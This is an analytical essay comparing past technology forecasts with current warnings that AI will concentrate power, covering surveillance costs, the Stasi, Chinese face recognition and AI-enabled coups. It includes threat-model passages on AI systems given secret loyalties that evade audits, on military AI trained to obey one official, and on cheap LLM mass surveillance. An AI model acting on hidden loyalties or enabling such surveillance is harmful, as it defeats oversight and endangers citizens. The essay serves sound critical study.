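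In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely technical innovations. Richard Albright had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90 to 95% to come true. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, and two kinds of human hibernation were among the four worst.

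Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. If four experts rated a forecast 1 ("Bingo") and four rated it 3 ("Not Yet"), it would pass, although half the panel thought that what it predicted had not happened. A forecast that was only early would normally fail, just like one that was wrong.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a study of non-fiction forecasts that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made for 30 or more years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky, who commissioned the study, thought this respectable but admitted that there was no clear benchmark. He had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, so he had a reason to want long-range forecasting to look possible.

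Luu objected that Karnofsky had left near misses out of the calculation instead of counting them as misses. For example, if 40 forecasts are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, the forecaster scores 50% when the near misses are dropped, 40% when they count as misses and 60% when they count as hits.

Wording also causes disputes. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years from then. Yuri Gagarin went into space twelve years later, so Heinlein was right on the ordinary meaning of the words. The scorers marked the forecast as incorrect because they assumed he meant travel for large numbers of people. A reader called simon questioned that assumption when Karnofsky posted the results on the forum LessWrong.

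Judges disagree widely about Kurzweil's record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 115 correct forecasts out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two, for a success rate of 86%. Luu checked the list Diamandis had used and put the rate at 7%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about whether the events happened as described. Leniency about dates explains little of it, since Kurzweil would still score 78% without the 12 late forecasts.

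The study of nuclear forecasts avoided some of these problems by using probabilities and fairly precise questions. Specialists had success forecasting nuclear weapons as far as 25 years ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers' reply to commentators, acknowledges that this was a surprise. It is the best evidence here that some long-range forecasting works. But the samples were small, specialists did no better than generalists on changes to national borders, and the researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. It is also much harder to see whether a company has gained power over a government than whether a country has tested a bomb.

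### Recent forecasts about AI

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have erred in the opposite direction from Burck's, by being too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

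Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible.

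Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described unusually rapid progress towards superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable forecasts were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

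The choice of forecasts also affects the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Four of the five settled by August were misses, including forecasts that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The loudest predictions are likely to be the boldest, and the site counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, so this result does not contradict Todd.

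Most of the forecasts Todd reviewed predicted slower progress than occurred, but these errors may not be independent. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his own forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, dozens of missed forecasts may come from the same mistake about one trend.

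We cannot judge forecasts about power from this record alone, because they depend on much more than what AI can do. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by now, even though its abilities improved much faster than they expected. Larger effects may still come, but anyone who says they are only late is making the "premature" defence and should give a date. Revenue is a closer measure of power than test scores are, and forecasters underestimated that too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But the companies compete with each other, and Anthropic's revenue did not stop the Pentagon from excluding its product.

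If a forecast of concentrated power depends on more capable AI, faster progress is a good reason to bring its date forward. It is much weaker evidence about who will hold that power or what form it will take, because the same progress that helps the leading company also gives better models to its rivals, its customers and governments.

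## Does AI remove the labour limits that held the old forecasts back?

If the mainframe-era forecasts failed only because some condition was missing, that condition was most plausibly enough labour. A mainframe could store and retrieve a record, but a person had to read it, interpret it and act on it. By 1978, Project Match had given officials more names than they could follow up. If AI can do that work, the old forecasts may have failed for a reason that no longer applies, and comparing the two periods could make us complacent.

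At least one writer of the time, Prisendorf, nearly anticipated this condition when he defended bureaucracy as a protection for privacy. But courts, voters and reluctant officials also restrained American governments, and reducing the labour needed for reading does not remove those restraints.

### What the Stasi needed

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how much labour close surveillance used to take. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the Stasi files authority. The country had 16 million people (DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008)), so the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants, or one employee or collaborator for every 57. Some of them spied abroad, so these ratios slightly overstate the effort at home. At the same ratios, China would need about 8 million full-time employees and 16.5 million collaborators.

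In October 1989 the Stasi had 2,192 officers working on reading the post alone. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, officers in postal uniforms sat in hidden rooms at the 15 main sorting offices and compared envelopes with boards of wanted names and addresses. Couriers took the suspicious letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours. From the 1970s the Stasi used more machines to open and close envelopes, yet the department's staff grew by 41.5% between 1979 and 1983. The machines may still have saved some work, since contact with the West was increasing, but people still had to read the letters.

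The Stasi also needed people to act on the information. According to a reader on the Stasi from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, it had its own remand prison in every district, and courts tried 2,572 people in 1988 after its investigations. By then it often avoided arresting political opponents, because trials damaged East Germany's reputation abroad. Instead, it secretly arranged for them to fail at work and lose their friends. More staff would therefore not necessarily have led to more trials.

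All this labour didn't save the government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and officials pulled back the forces they had assembled to stop the march. Three months later a crowd stormed the Stasi's headquarters. The Stasi knew a great deal about its opponents but could not use that knowledge once too many people were on the streets.

### The price of reading everything

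The Stasi opened selected letters, but it could not have read everything. If a million people each produce 10,000 words a day in messages, calls and conversations, that makes 10 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading it all would take about 83,000 people. That is nearly as many as the Stasi's whole full-time staff, and they would cover only one sixteenth of East Germany's population.

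In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave a standard price of $0.10 per million input tokens for Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. Three words make about four tokens by a common rule of thumb, so 10 billion words are about 13.3 billion tokens.

| Method | Cost per day for a million people |
|---|---|
| 83,333 human readers, at an assumed $100 a day each | $8.3 million |
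| GPT-6 Astra | $133,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1,333 |

At Luna's price, reading everything one person says and writes costs about 49 cents a year. Writing a 75-word note on each person every day would add only about 4% to either model's bill, though long reasoning before each note could nearly double that bill. OpenAI might well refuse to do this work, but a government could run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the prices are still a rough guide.

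This calculation covers only words that are already text. OpenAI charges $0.017 a minute for live transcription. If people speak all their 10,000 words at 150 words a minute, transcribing them costs about $1.13 million a day, 850 times as much as using Luna to read the transcripts. A government could probably find a cheaper method, but monitoring speech would still cost far more than monitoring messages.

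The sum also leaves out the cost of collecting the words. Collection is easiest where people do nearly everything through a few apps. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, describes a United Nations report that says WeChat and Alipay leave comprehensive records of what their Chinese users do. A conversation in a kitchen leaves no such record unless somebody has put a microphone there. The Stasi used informers to learn what people said in private, and AI might replace some informers online. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines a scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that earn the trust of protesters and join their private group chats.

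Finally, officials have to deal with the results. If the model flags 1% of the million people each day and an official spends an hour on each case, the government needs 1,250 officials. If each case takes two days, it needs 20,000. Many of the flags will be false, especially if the model is used to detect something rare. AI cuts the labour a great deal, but the amount left depends mainly on how many people the model flags and how carefully officials check them.

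A government could do less follow-up if people changed their behaviour just because they thought a machine was reading their messages. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites a warning that cheap monitoring could make people censor themselves. But that effect may not last without enforcement. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with national social surveys. People complied significantly more when the surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying.

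### Analysts, officials and enforcers

The calculation above is about analysts, whose work AI can most easily do. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Chinese police can use language models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, and to get advice on where to send patrols. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), he expects such models to take over much of the work that officers in command centres do now.

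British intelligence agencies are probably using AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets, according to *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study by the campaign group Privacy International. The study cannot confirm this because the agencies keep nearly all of their AI use secret. Some Chinese evidence is also about plans more than practice. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) reports that police in Fujian have patented a system to detect "potential mass incidents" from sound sensors, cameras and official reports, but a patent does not show that the system works or is in use.

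Officials, by contrast, decide what happens to people and carry out those decisions through other institutions. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced software for running cities that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and two Chinese cities, Wuyishan and Yichang, are the first to get it. According to Weber, people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. He also describes hypothetical software that could cancel a dissident's travel bookings and send discouraging messages to a protester's friends.

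Better evidence suggests that governments use AI to supervise officials more than to replace them. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by the sociologist Han Zhang and his team, who collected 51,611 Chinese government contracts. Many cities employ grid workers, who watch over households and settle disputes. These workers often avoid the dull or risky parts of the job, and their superiors used to struggle to detect this. Now many must carry phones that track them, and must upload live photographs to show that they are on patrol. Cities that monitored grid workers this way had significantly fewer protests. These cities may have differed from the others in other ways. But if the effect is real, a government can weaken the labour limit by getting more work out of the people it already has.

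Police and soldiers also matter because they can refuse orders. If an order needs all of 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that it goes ahead is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If machines do most of the work and only two people have to agree, that chance rises to 81%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers are more likely to refuse when they see others refuse, but the risk to the person giving the order still falls as fewer people have to take part.

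There is little evidence that AI has removed these labour limits. Police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025, but Weber writes that Chinese robots may only identify suspicious behaviour, not arrest anyone. He quotes a police maxim, "digital assistants, not digital deciders", though he expects robots to arrest dissidents eventually. Authorities can already use computers to punish people remotely. A ticket system can block a dissident from buying a train ticket, much as it does for people on China's court blacklist, and no officer has to agree to stop the dissident at the station.

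### Face recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), is the most careful early test of whether AI helps a government control its population. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases from makers of face-recognition software.

Local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. This makes it hard to tell whether the software works, because the places that own most of it are also the ones that had the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects protests but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They let a statistical method choose the combinations of weather that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they asked whether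 protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

If the software suppresses protest, *c* should be negative. With all variables measured in standard deviations, *b* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23. Protest-friendly weather therefore has an effect of 0.92 in a place with average police AI and 0.69, a quarter less, in a place one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought cameras along with the software, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that recording people had little effect without software to identify them.

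The main estimate has a standard error of 0.12, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half. The researchers also could not randomly assign the software to police forces. But they found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run places both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

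Beraja and colleagues also found that a year after buying the software, police forces hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Face recognition apparently replaced some officers on the street while creating work for people who could use its results. Language models may now be able to do some of that desk work, but the researchers could not test this because their data end in 2020. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

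Protests have continued since then. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), cites disputes over land seizures and unpaid wages, and the large protests against lockdowns in 2022. It argues that control in China still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres through the night for fun. The authorities could watch them for weeks with drones and cameras, but in Weber's account the rides still came as a shock.

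The software has also spread abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These governments evidently expect it to help, although buying it doesn't prove that it does.

### What cheap labour does not change

A government may be able to read everything without having the legal right to do so. The appeals court that blocked ICE's mass requests for tax records objected to the lack of individual review. Rules requiring such review protected people partly because it was expensive. An agency with a language model could cheaply produce a plausible paragraph about each person it asked about, and courts would have to decide whether that counts as individual review.

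The law may also have gaps or exemptions. Bondank (2026) argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that American law has not caught up with Flock, whose licence-plate readers can now track dissenters. Privacy International found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules that apply to others.

Rival agencies are a different kind of limit, because rulers often want them. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that Chinese surveillance takes so many people partly because the party keeps several competing security services, so that none of them controls what the leaders know. Replacing them all with one AI system would save labour but make the leaders dependent on whoever runs it. In a federal country, the rivals may have their own legal powers. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital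 Police State*, wants American states to use these powers to keep personal data away from federal agencies. By February 2026, the Massachusetts Senate had passed such a privacy bill, and the state's House was still considering it.

Citizens and courts can use cheap analysis too. At Astra's price, a defence lawyer could have 10,000 pages of evidence read for about $50. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* describes activists using face recognition to identify police officers who hid their names at protests. One of them checked Portland's ban on the technology and found that it did not cover private use. But the lawyer can read only the files the other side hands over, and identifying a violent officer does not by itself get that officer punished. Cheaper analysis is most useful to whoever already has the data and the power to act on it, which is usually the government.

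An AI model might refuse to help with surveillance, much as a Stasi officer could lose a letter on purpose. Developers can train models to turn down requests to track dissidents, and even a simple instruction to protect privacy made the models in Wen and Li's experiment name far fewer people. However, a government can choose a different model, or retrain an open-weight one until it complies. Refusals therefore hinder a small police force that rents a commercial model more than a state with its own developers. Refusals can also help governments censor information. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how authoritarian control of information reappears in the rules about what models will not discuss.

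### Which old forecasts become more plausible?

AI does most to strengthen the forecast that people would lose their practical anonymity, because it has cut the cost of reading by a factor of dozens or thousands, depending on the model. It also makes the surveillance system that Armer's group designed for the KGB more plausible. A record of every payment is of limited use until somebody can work out what it means, and in 1971 that would have taken an enormous staff.

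AI also makes Leavitt and Whisler's forecast somewhat more plausible, because it lets head office handle more. Weber describes a political version in which Chinese leaders want to watch events directly instead of relying on local officials who play down riots. But the other reasons for delegating remain, and branch managers can use the same models.

Removing the labour limits does very little to support the forecast of a single federal dossier. If a model can read twenty separate files whenever an official asks a question, there is less reason to merge them. It also doesn't support Greenberger's forecast of one or two giant computing companies, which depended on the cost of machines and software rather than on who would read the output.

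The fear of a government that could make everybody obey is the hardest to judge. Officials can already punish people without sending anyone to their homes, by blocking tickets and payments, but a government still needs willing people to clear a square or hold a prisoner. This fear would become much more plausible if a state allowed its robots to make arrests.

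## Which errors do forecasts of AI power concentration repeat?

Writers who warn today that AI will concentrate power mostly begin with labour. If AI can do people's work, whoever controls it will need the cooperation of fewer workers, soldiers and officials. This is a better starting point than the size of a data centre, since governments and companies have depended on other people's labour. But a forecast that starts there can still go wrong, for example by treating a lead in AI as permanent.

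Checking forecasts for these errors can easily be unfair, because any long warning will contain a careless sentence, and a writer who leaves something out may have been answering a narrower question. A text should therefore count as repeating an error only if its argument relies on the error and its writers don't correct it themselves.

### Power without a workforce

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for people choosing careers, sets out the labour argument at length. It has five main premises:

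- AI will do a large share of the work that people now do.
- Income will therefore move from workers to the owners of capital, and small groups will be able to carry out huge projects without recruiting many people.
- The companies or governments with the best AI will gain most, especially if automated AI research gives one of them a runaway lead.
- They can turn this advantage into political power by seizing institutions, by becoming rich enough to bypass them, or by interfering with what everybody else knows.
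- Once a few people hold that much power, others will find it very hard to take it back.

Hadshar worries that AI will remove the need to persuade many people that a huge project is worth doing, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, so anyone who attempts something on that scale today needs broad cooperation. Hadshar does not infer power from hardware, and writes that "just having really good AI doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions".

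The argument does not require a runaway lead, although one would strengthen it. Even if ten companies compete to replace workers, wages may fall and income may move to people who own shares, land or chips. Competition between the companies would mainly affect which owners gain.

Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may not speed up AI research very much, competition may keep good models available to everyone, and voters, journalists and powerful people with something to lose may defend themselves. She thinks extreme concentration is likely enough "to be very concerning", but gives no probability.

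The dated forecasts she cites are about automation. In a survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Both questions were about what machines would be able to do, not when employers would adopt them, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording affected the answers.

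80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a scenario in which an invented company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. The American government then puts all AI development under a secret council, and Apex gains influence over the council by providing it with security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated.

If the United States began with a quarter of world output, tripling it would raise the share to a half. This would still be a long way from controlling the world through wealth alone. Hadshar notes that a country trying to outgrow everybody else would need to start with more than half. To go from 25% to 99%, an economy has to grow about 300 times as much as the rest of the world's:

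(99/1) ÷ (25/75) = 297

At 30% growth a year, against 3% elsewhere, this would take about 24 years. So the executives in the scenario owe their power by 2035 mainly to their AI systems, whose "thousands of subtle nudges" steer every major decision their way. The forecast does not make the works-as-designed assumption, even though nothing goes wrong for the executives, because Hadshar says outside the scenario that nobody yet knows how well AI persuasion will work.

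### Coups by machine

Hadshar has also written with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden about AI-enabled coups, and 80,000 Hours describes three ways one might happen. Developers could train military AI to obey a particular official instead of the law. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which later systems might inherit. A company or country that was far ahead in hacking could take control of another's military systems.

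A coup can succeed with very few people if the rest of the army stays out of it. Hadshar cites 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. She also cites 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, but French troops restored him within days. The Gabon case suggests that a small force can seize a government without being able to keep it. Hadshar similarly writes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a coup would be only one step towards extreme concentration.

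The argument also depends on the hijacked systems working during the coup. Plotters can't rehearse a coup under real conditions, and a secret loyalty has to survive testing and retraining by people who may be looking for it. Hadshar accepts that such loyalties are so far very basic and easy to detect, but points out that auditors may not get enough access and that an army in a hurry may skip tests. She quotes a 30% chance, from the forecasting site Metaculus, that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. This forecast is easy to score, but it concerns only one of the conditions for a coup.

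### AI as oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive citizens to tax, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Economists call the bad results the resource curse. Drago and Laine's argument runs as follows:

- AI will become able to do most paid work better and more cheaply than people.
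- Companies will replace their staff, because competitors will do so if they don't.
- States will then get their money from AI companies and their customers, instead of from taxes on people's work.
- States and companies invest in people mainly because people make them money or could threaten their power.
- They will therefore stop investing in people, unless somebody changes the incentives.

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to cut increasingly senior jobs, until some firms have only their top executives left, or nobody. Leavitt and Whisler had expected computers to shrink middle management. Hadshar considers a third possibility, in which entry-level jobs go first and companies need more managers to supervise AI agents. Plausible reasoning about the same kind of organisation has led to three different forecasts, so none of them warrants great confidence.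 Drago and Laine allow for delays from regulation, unions and sceptical managers. They also think some firms will wait for a recession or bad results before making large cuts, which fits what Pinsonneault and Kraemer found about earlier layoffs.

The evidence about oil supports the argument less than the comparison suggests. Drago and Laine quote a study by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some oil states provide generous welfare because their rulers fear revolt. Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but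 those with fairly strong democracies did not.

This resembles the pattern Kraemer and Dutton found in American cities, where the effect of computers depended on who already held power. It suggests that AI might turn out well for Norway and badly for Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine reply that AI will be a stronger curse than oil, because it won't run out and will eventually need no human workers. They also expect surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless, so rulers would no longer have the fear of revolt that helped Omanis.

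Their case therefore depends heavily on effective AI surveillance. They predict that rulers "could spot nearly all major threats to their power", but they don't discuss false alarms. The conclusion could still be right for the worst governments, since a dictator may not mind locking up innocent people, but it applies much less well to a government that has to justify each arrest in court.

Drago and Laine also come close to the architecture inference when they discuss remedies. They write that personal computers turned computing from a centralising tool into "a decentralizing force", and they hope AI that people can run at home will do something similar. The Irvine researchers found no general tendency for computers to centralise or decentralise power.

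The cost of running models may also work against this hope. Drago and Laine note that data centres make AI cheap by pooling requests from many users. Someone who uses a chip at home for one hour a day pays for the other 23 as well, so each hour of use costs 24 times as much as on an identical chip that is always busy. This was the original case for time-sharing. Drago and Laine suggest technical guarantees of privacy for people who rent computing power. These would help with secrecy, but the owner could still raise the price or refuse the customer.

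They don't rely on hardware alone, however. They also want ordinary people to own AI businesses and data, and democratic institutions to become stronger. Their history of weapons likewise considers more than hardware. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield, while iron armed whole armies and dispersed power. This argument is based on what a technology costs and how many people can use it, which is a better basis than where it is located. But they admit that incentives don't determine everything, and that cultures and governments are slow to change.

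### What counts as extreme concentration?

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define it by three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use that power to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs claim that AI could bring about all three, because leaders may no longer need generals, officials or workers who could turn against them.

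The definition guards against the architecture inference, since owning chips could satisfy only its first part. Stead and Hobbs do cite hardware figures, including that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that those three together with Meta and Oracle own 71%, which would leave at most about 4% for Meta and Oracle combined. Stead and Hobbs may be counting something different, such as capacity for rent, but their argument does not depend on the exact figure.

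This kind of definition is useful for deciding which dangers to study, but it is hard to apply to an actual case. We could observe a group gaining power and using it against most people, but we could not observe that nobody would ever reverse this. A workable test might be whether the arrangement had survived 20 years and the death or removal of its first leader, but a warning based on that test would come late.

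### The audit

The table covers these three texts. "Avoids" means the writers make a point that rules out the error, and "does not address" means they do not discuss the subject, which may be reasonable.

| Error | 80,000 Hours | Drago and Laine | Stead and Hobbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture inference | Avoids: good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge" | Partly commits: personal computers made computing "a decentralizing force" | Avoids: power "needs to actually be exercised" to do harm |
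| Central-file image | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address: lists "mass surveillance" without saying how it would work |
| Overlooking voluntary disclosure | Partly avoids: people come to depend on "biased AI advisors" | Avoids: warns against trades that "unfairly cheaply" give data away | Does not address |
| Settlement assumption | Avoids: powerful people might "simply remove mitigations" | Avoids for laws, which "alone won't be stable"; partly commits for wealth, "a permanent advantage" | Does not address for laws; makes permanence part of the definition |
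| Works-as-designed assumption | Avoids: fear of misaligned AI may deter power grabs | Partly commits: rulers "could spot nearly all major threats" | Does not address |
| Can it be scored? | Only in parts, such as dates for automation | Partly: suggests watching tax revenue | Not yet: no dates or probabilities |

None of these writers repeats all of the mainframe-era errors. They better explain why control of a machine might matter, and two of the three explicitly expect protections to weaken.

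The settlement assumption, which tempted people in the 1960s to think that a defeated data bank would not return, also appears in Drago and Laine's forecast. They are inclined to think that whoever is rich when AI replaces labour will stay on top, and that the children of the future will trace their status to an uncle at OpenAI. Their reason is that people without capital could no longer work their way up, but owners can also lose their wealth to one another, to governments, or in a war. Drago and Laine also treat the centralising policies that might follow an AI disaster as permanent, calling them "one-way tickets to the intelligence curse". Governments do tend to keep powers they gain in a crisis, but Congress banned Operation TIPS only months after officials proposed it.

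All three texts discuss personal information much less than writers did in the 1960s. Hadshar worries that AI advisers will bias what people believe, but she does not discuss what people tell those advisers, although knowing someone's debts and fears should make it easier for a system to persuade them. Drago and Laine want every person to have an AI closely fitted to their own judgement and taste. People would have to reveal far more about themselves for this than they have in any census. This might be safe if each model ran on its owner's machine, but a company that ran them all would hold the kind of personal files that Vance Packard warned about.

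### Slower and vaguer warnings

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a different forecast, in which people in general slowly lose influence over the systems that run society as AI improves step by step. Power may pass to AI systems instead of a human elite, even if no AI is hostile and there is no single breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe.

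Unlike the scenarios with a coup or a runaway lead, this one would not leave people who trusted it waiting for one dramatic event. But gradual change makes the forecast hard to score. If people have somewhat less influence over the economy in 2030 than in 2025, observers could disagree about whether that is the beginning of the catastrophe or ordinary economic change.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. So far AI has kept progressing, mostly faster than forecasters expected. The assumption that people will keep losing power is more doubtful, since those who notice that they are losing influence may try to stop it.

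Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei warned in his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology" of personal fortunes "well into the trillions", which would give a few people outsize political influence. In an interview, Amodei also said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration already happening in his industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

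Amodei's warning has an actor and something close to a threshold, since anyone can check whether a person is worth more than a trillion dollars. The political influence that money buys is harder to check. Angelo's article appeared on 24 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Amodei could be right about the wealth of people like himself, yet a government may still be able to give them orders. Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a "warning shot" for how power might become concentrated, which is reasonable if the government is the actor to watch.

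### Mirror-image errors

Sceptics can make the same errors in the opposite direction. They reverse the architecture inference when they argue that open-weight models will disperse power because anyone can download them. This is a good argument against a monopoly on the model itself, but computing power can still be concentrated. If a government has enough chips to run a million copies of a model and a newspaper can afford only ten copies of the same model, the government can read 100,000 times as many documents.

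Drago and Laine point out that price matters too. An AI system that costs $20,000 a year might be a bargain for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for most individuals. Falling prices help individuals, but they also let the company run more copies.

Sceptics can also wrongly conclude that power is dispersed because they looked for a single controller and found several competing companies. Someone who looked for one central file and was reassured to find twenty made a similar mistake. Several AI companies could all obey the same government, or they could compete fiercely while workers lost bargaining power to all of them.

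Past false alarms are better evidence, but they support less than people often claim. People have warned before that machines would destroy most jobs, and new jobs appeared. One simple method for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen on each of *n* occasions, and we began with no idea how likely it was, the chance that it happens next time is:

1/(*n* + 2)

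After five false alarms this gives 14%, and after twenty it gives about 5%. Even a long run of false alarms would leave a risk worth taking seriously if the harm were great enough. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. 80,000 Hours argues that AI is different because earlier machines replaced only some kinds of work, while AI companies are trying to build something that can do nearly all of it. A sceptic can fairly answer that people said earlier machines were different too. The disagreement is then about what AI will be able to do, which can't be settled by counting past false alarms.

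The same caution applies to trust in institutions. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. Inferring that they never will assumes that the conditions protecting them are permanent, but part of that protection came from soldiers who might refuse an order. Sceptics who argue that AI makes too many mistakes to concentrate power also have to explain why mistakes would prevent it. Robodebt wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people, and most of them paid something.

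### What the forecasters can reply

We shouldn't give the Apex scenario a Brier score or mark it as a failed prediction in 2029. Hadshar could fairly object, because she says that its companies are made up and that events could go many other ways. A detailed story is always less likely than the general danger it illustrates, because every added detail also has to be true.

Many people who had never read the economists' plan for a National Data Center remembered the picture of one computer that knew everything. Readers who remember Apex will likewise watch for a company that quietly captures the government. They may pay less attention to a government that captures a company, which 80,000 Hours also discusses but does not illustrate at the same length. Two short scenarios with different winners would reduce this risk.

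The forecasters can also say that a danger need not be likely to deserve a warning. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%, since:

$1 billion ÷ (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 0.001

If a precaution against AI concentrating power is worth taking whenever the chance of that outcome is above 0.1%, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 5% and a sceptic who thinks it is 1% should both take it, without settling their disagreement first. This is a strong reply to anyone who demands proof before acting. But it requires a reason to think the chance is above 0.1%, and a vivid scenario does not show that it is.

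The calculation also assumes that the safeguard has no bad effects. Hadshar warns that giving officials more control over AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for the officials to do so. If a rule cut the risk from companies from 2% to 1% but raised the risk from officials from 1% to 2.5%, the total risk would rise. She adds that warnings may also backfire, by giving ambitious people ideas or by convincing rivals that they must grab power first.

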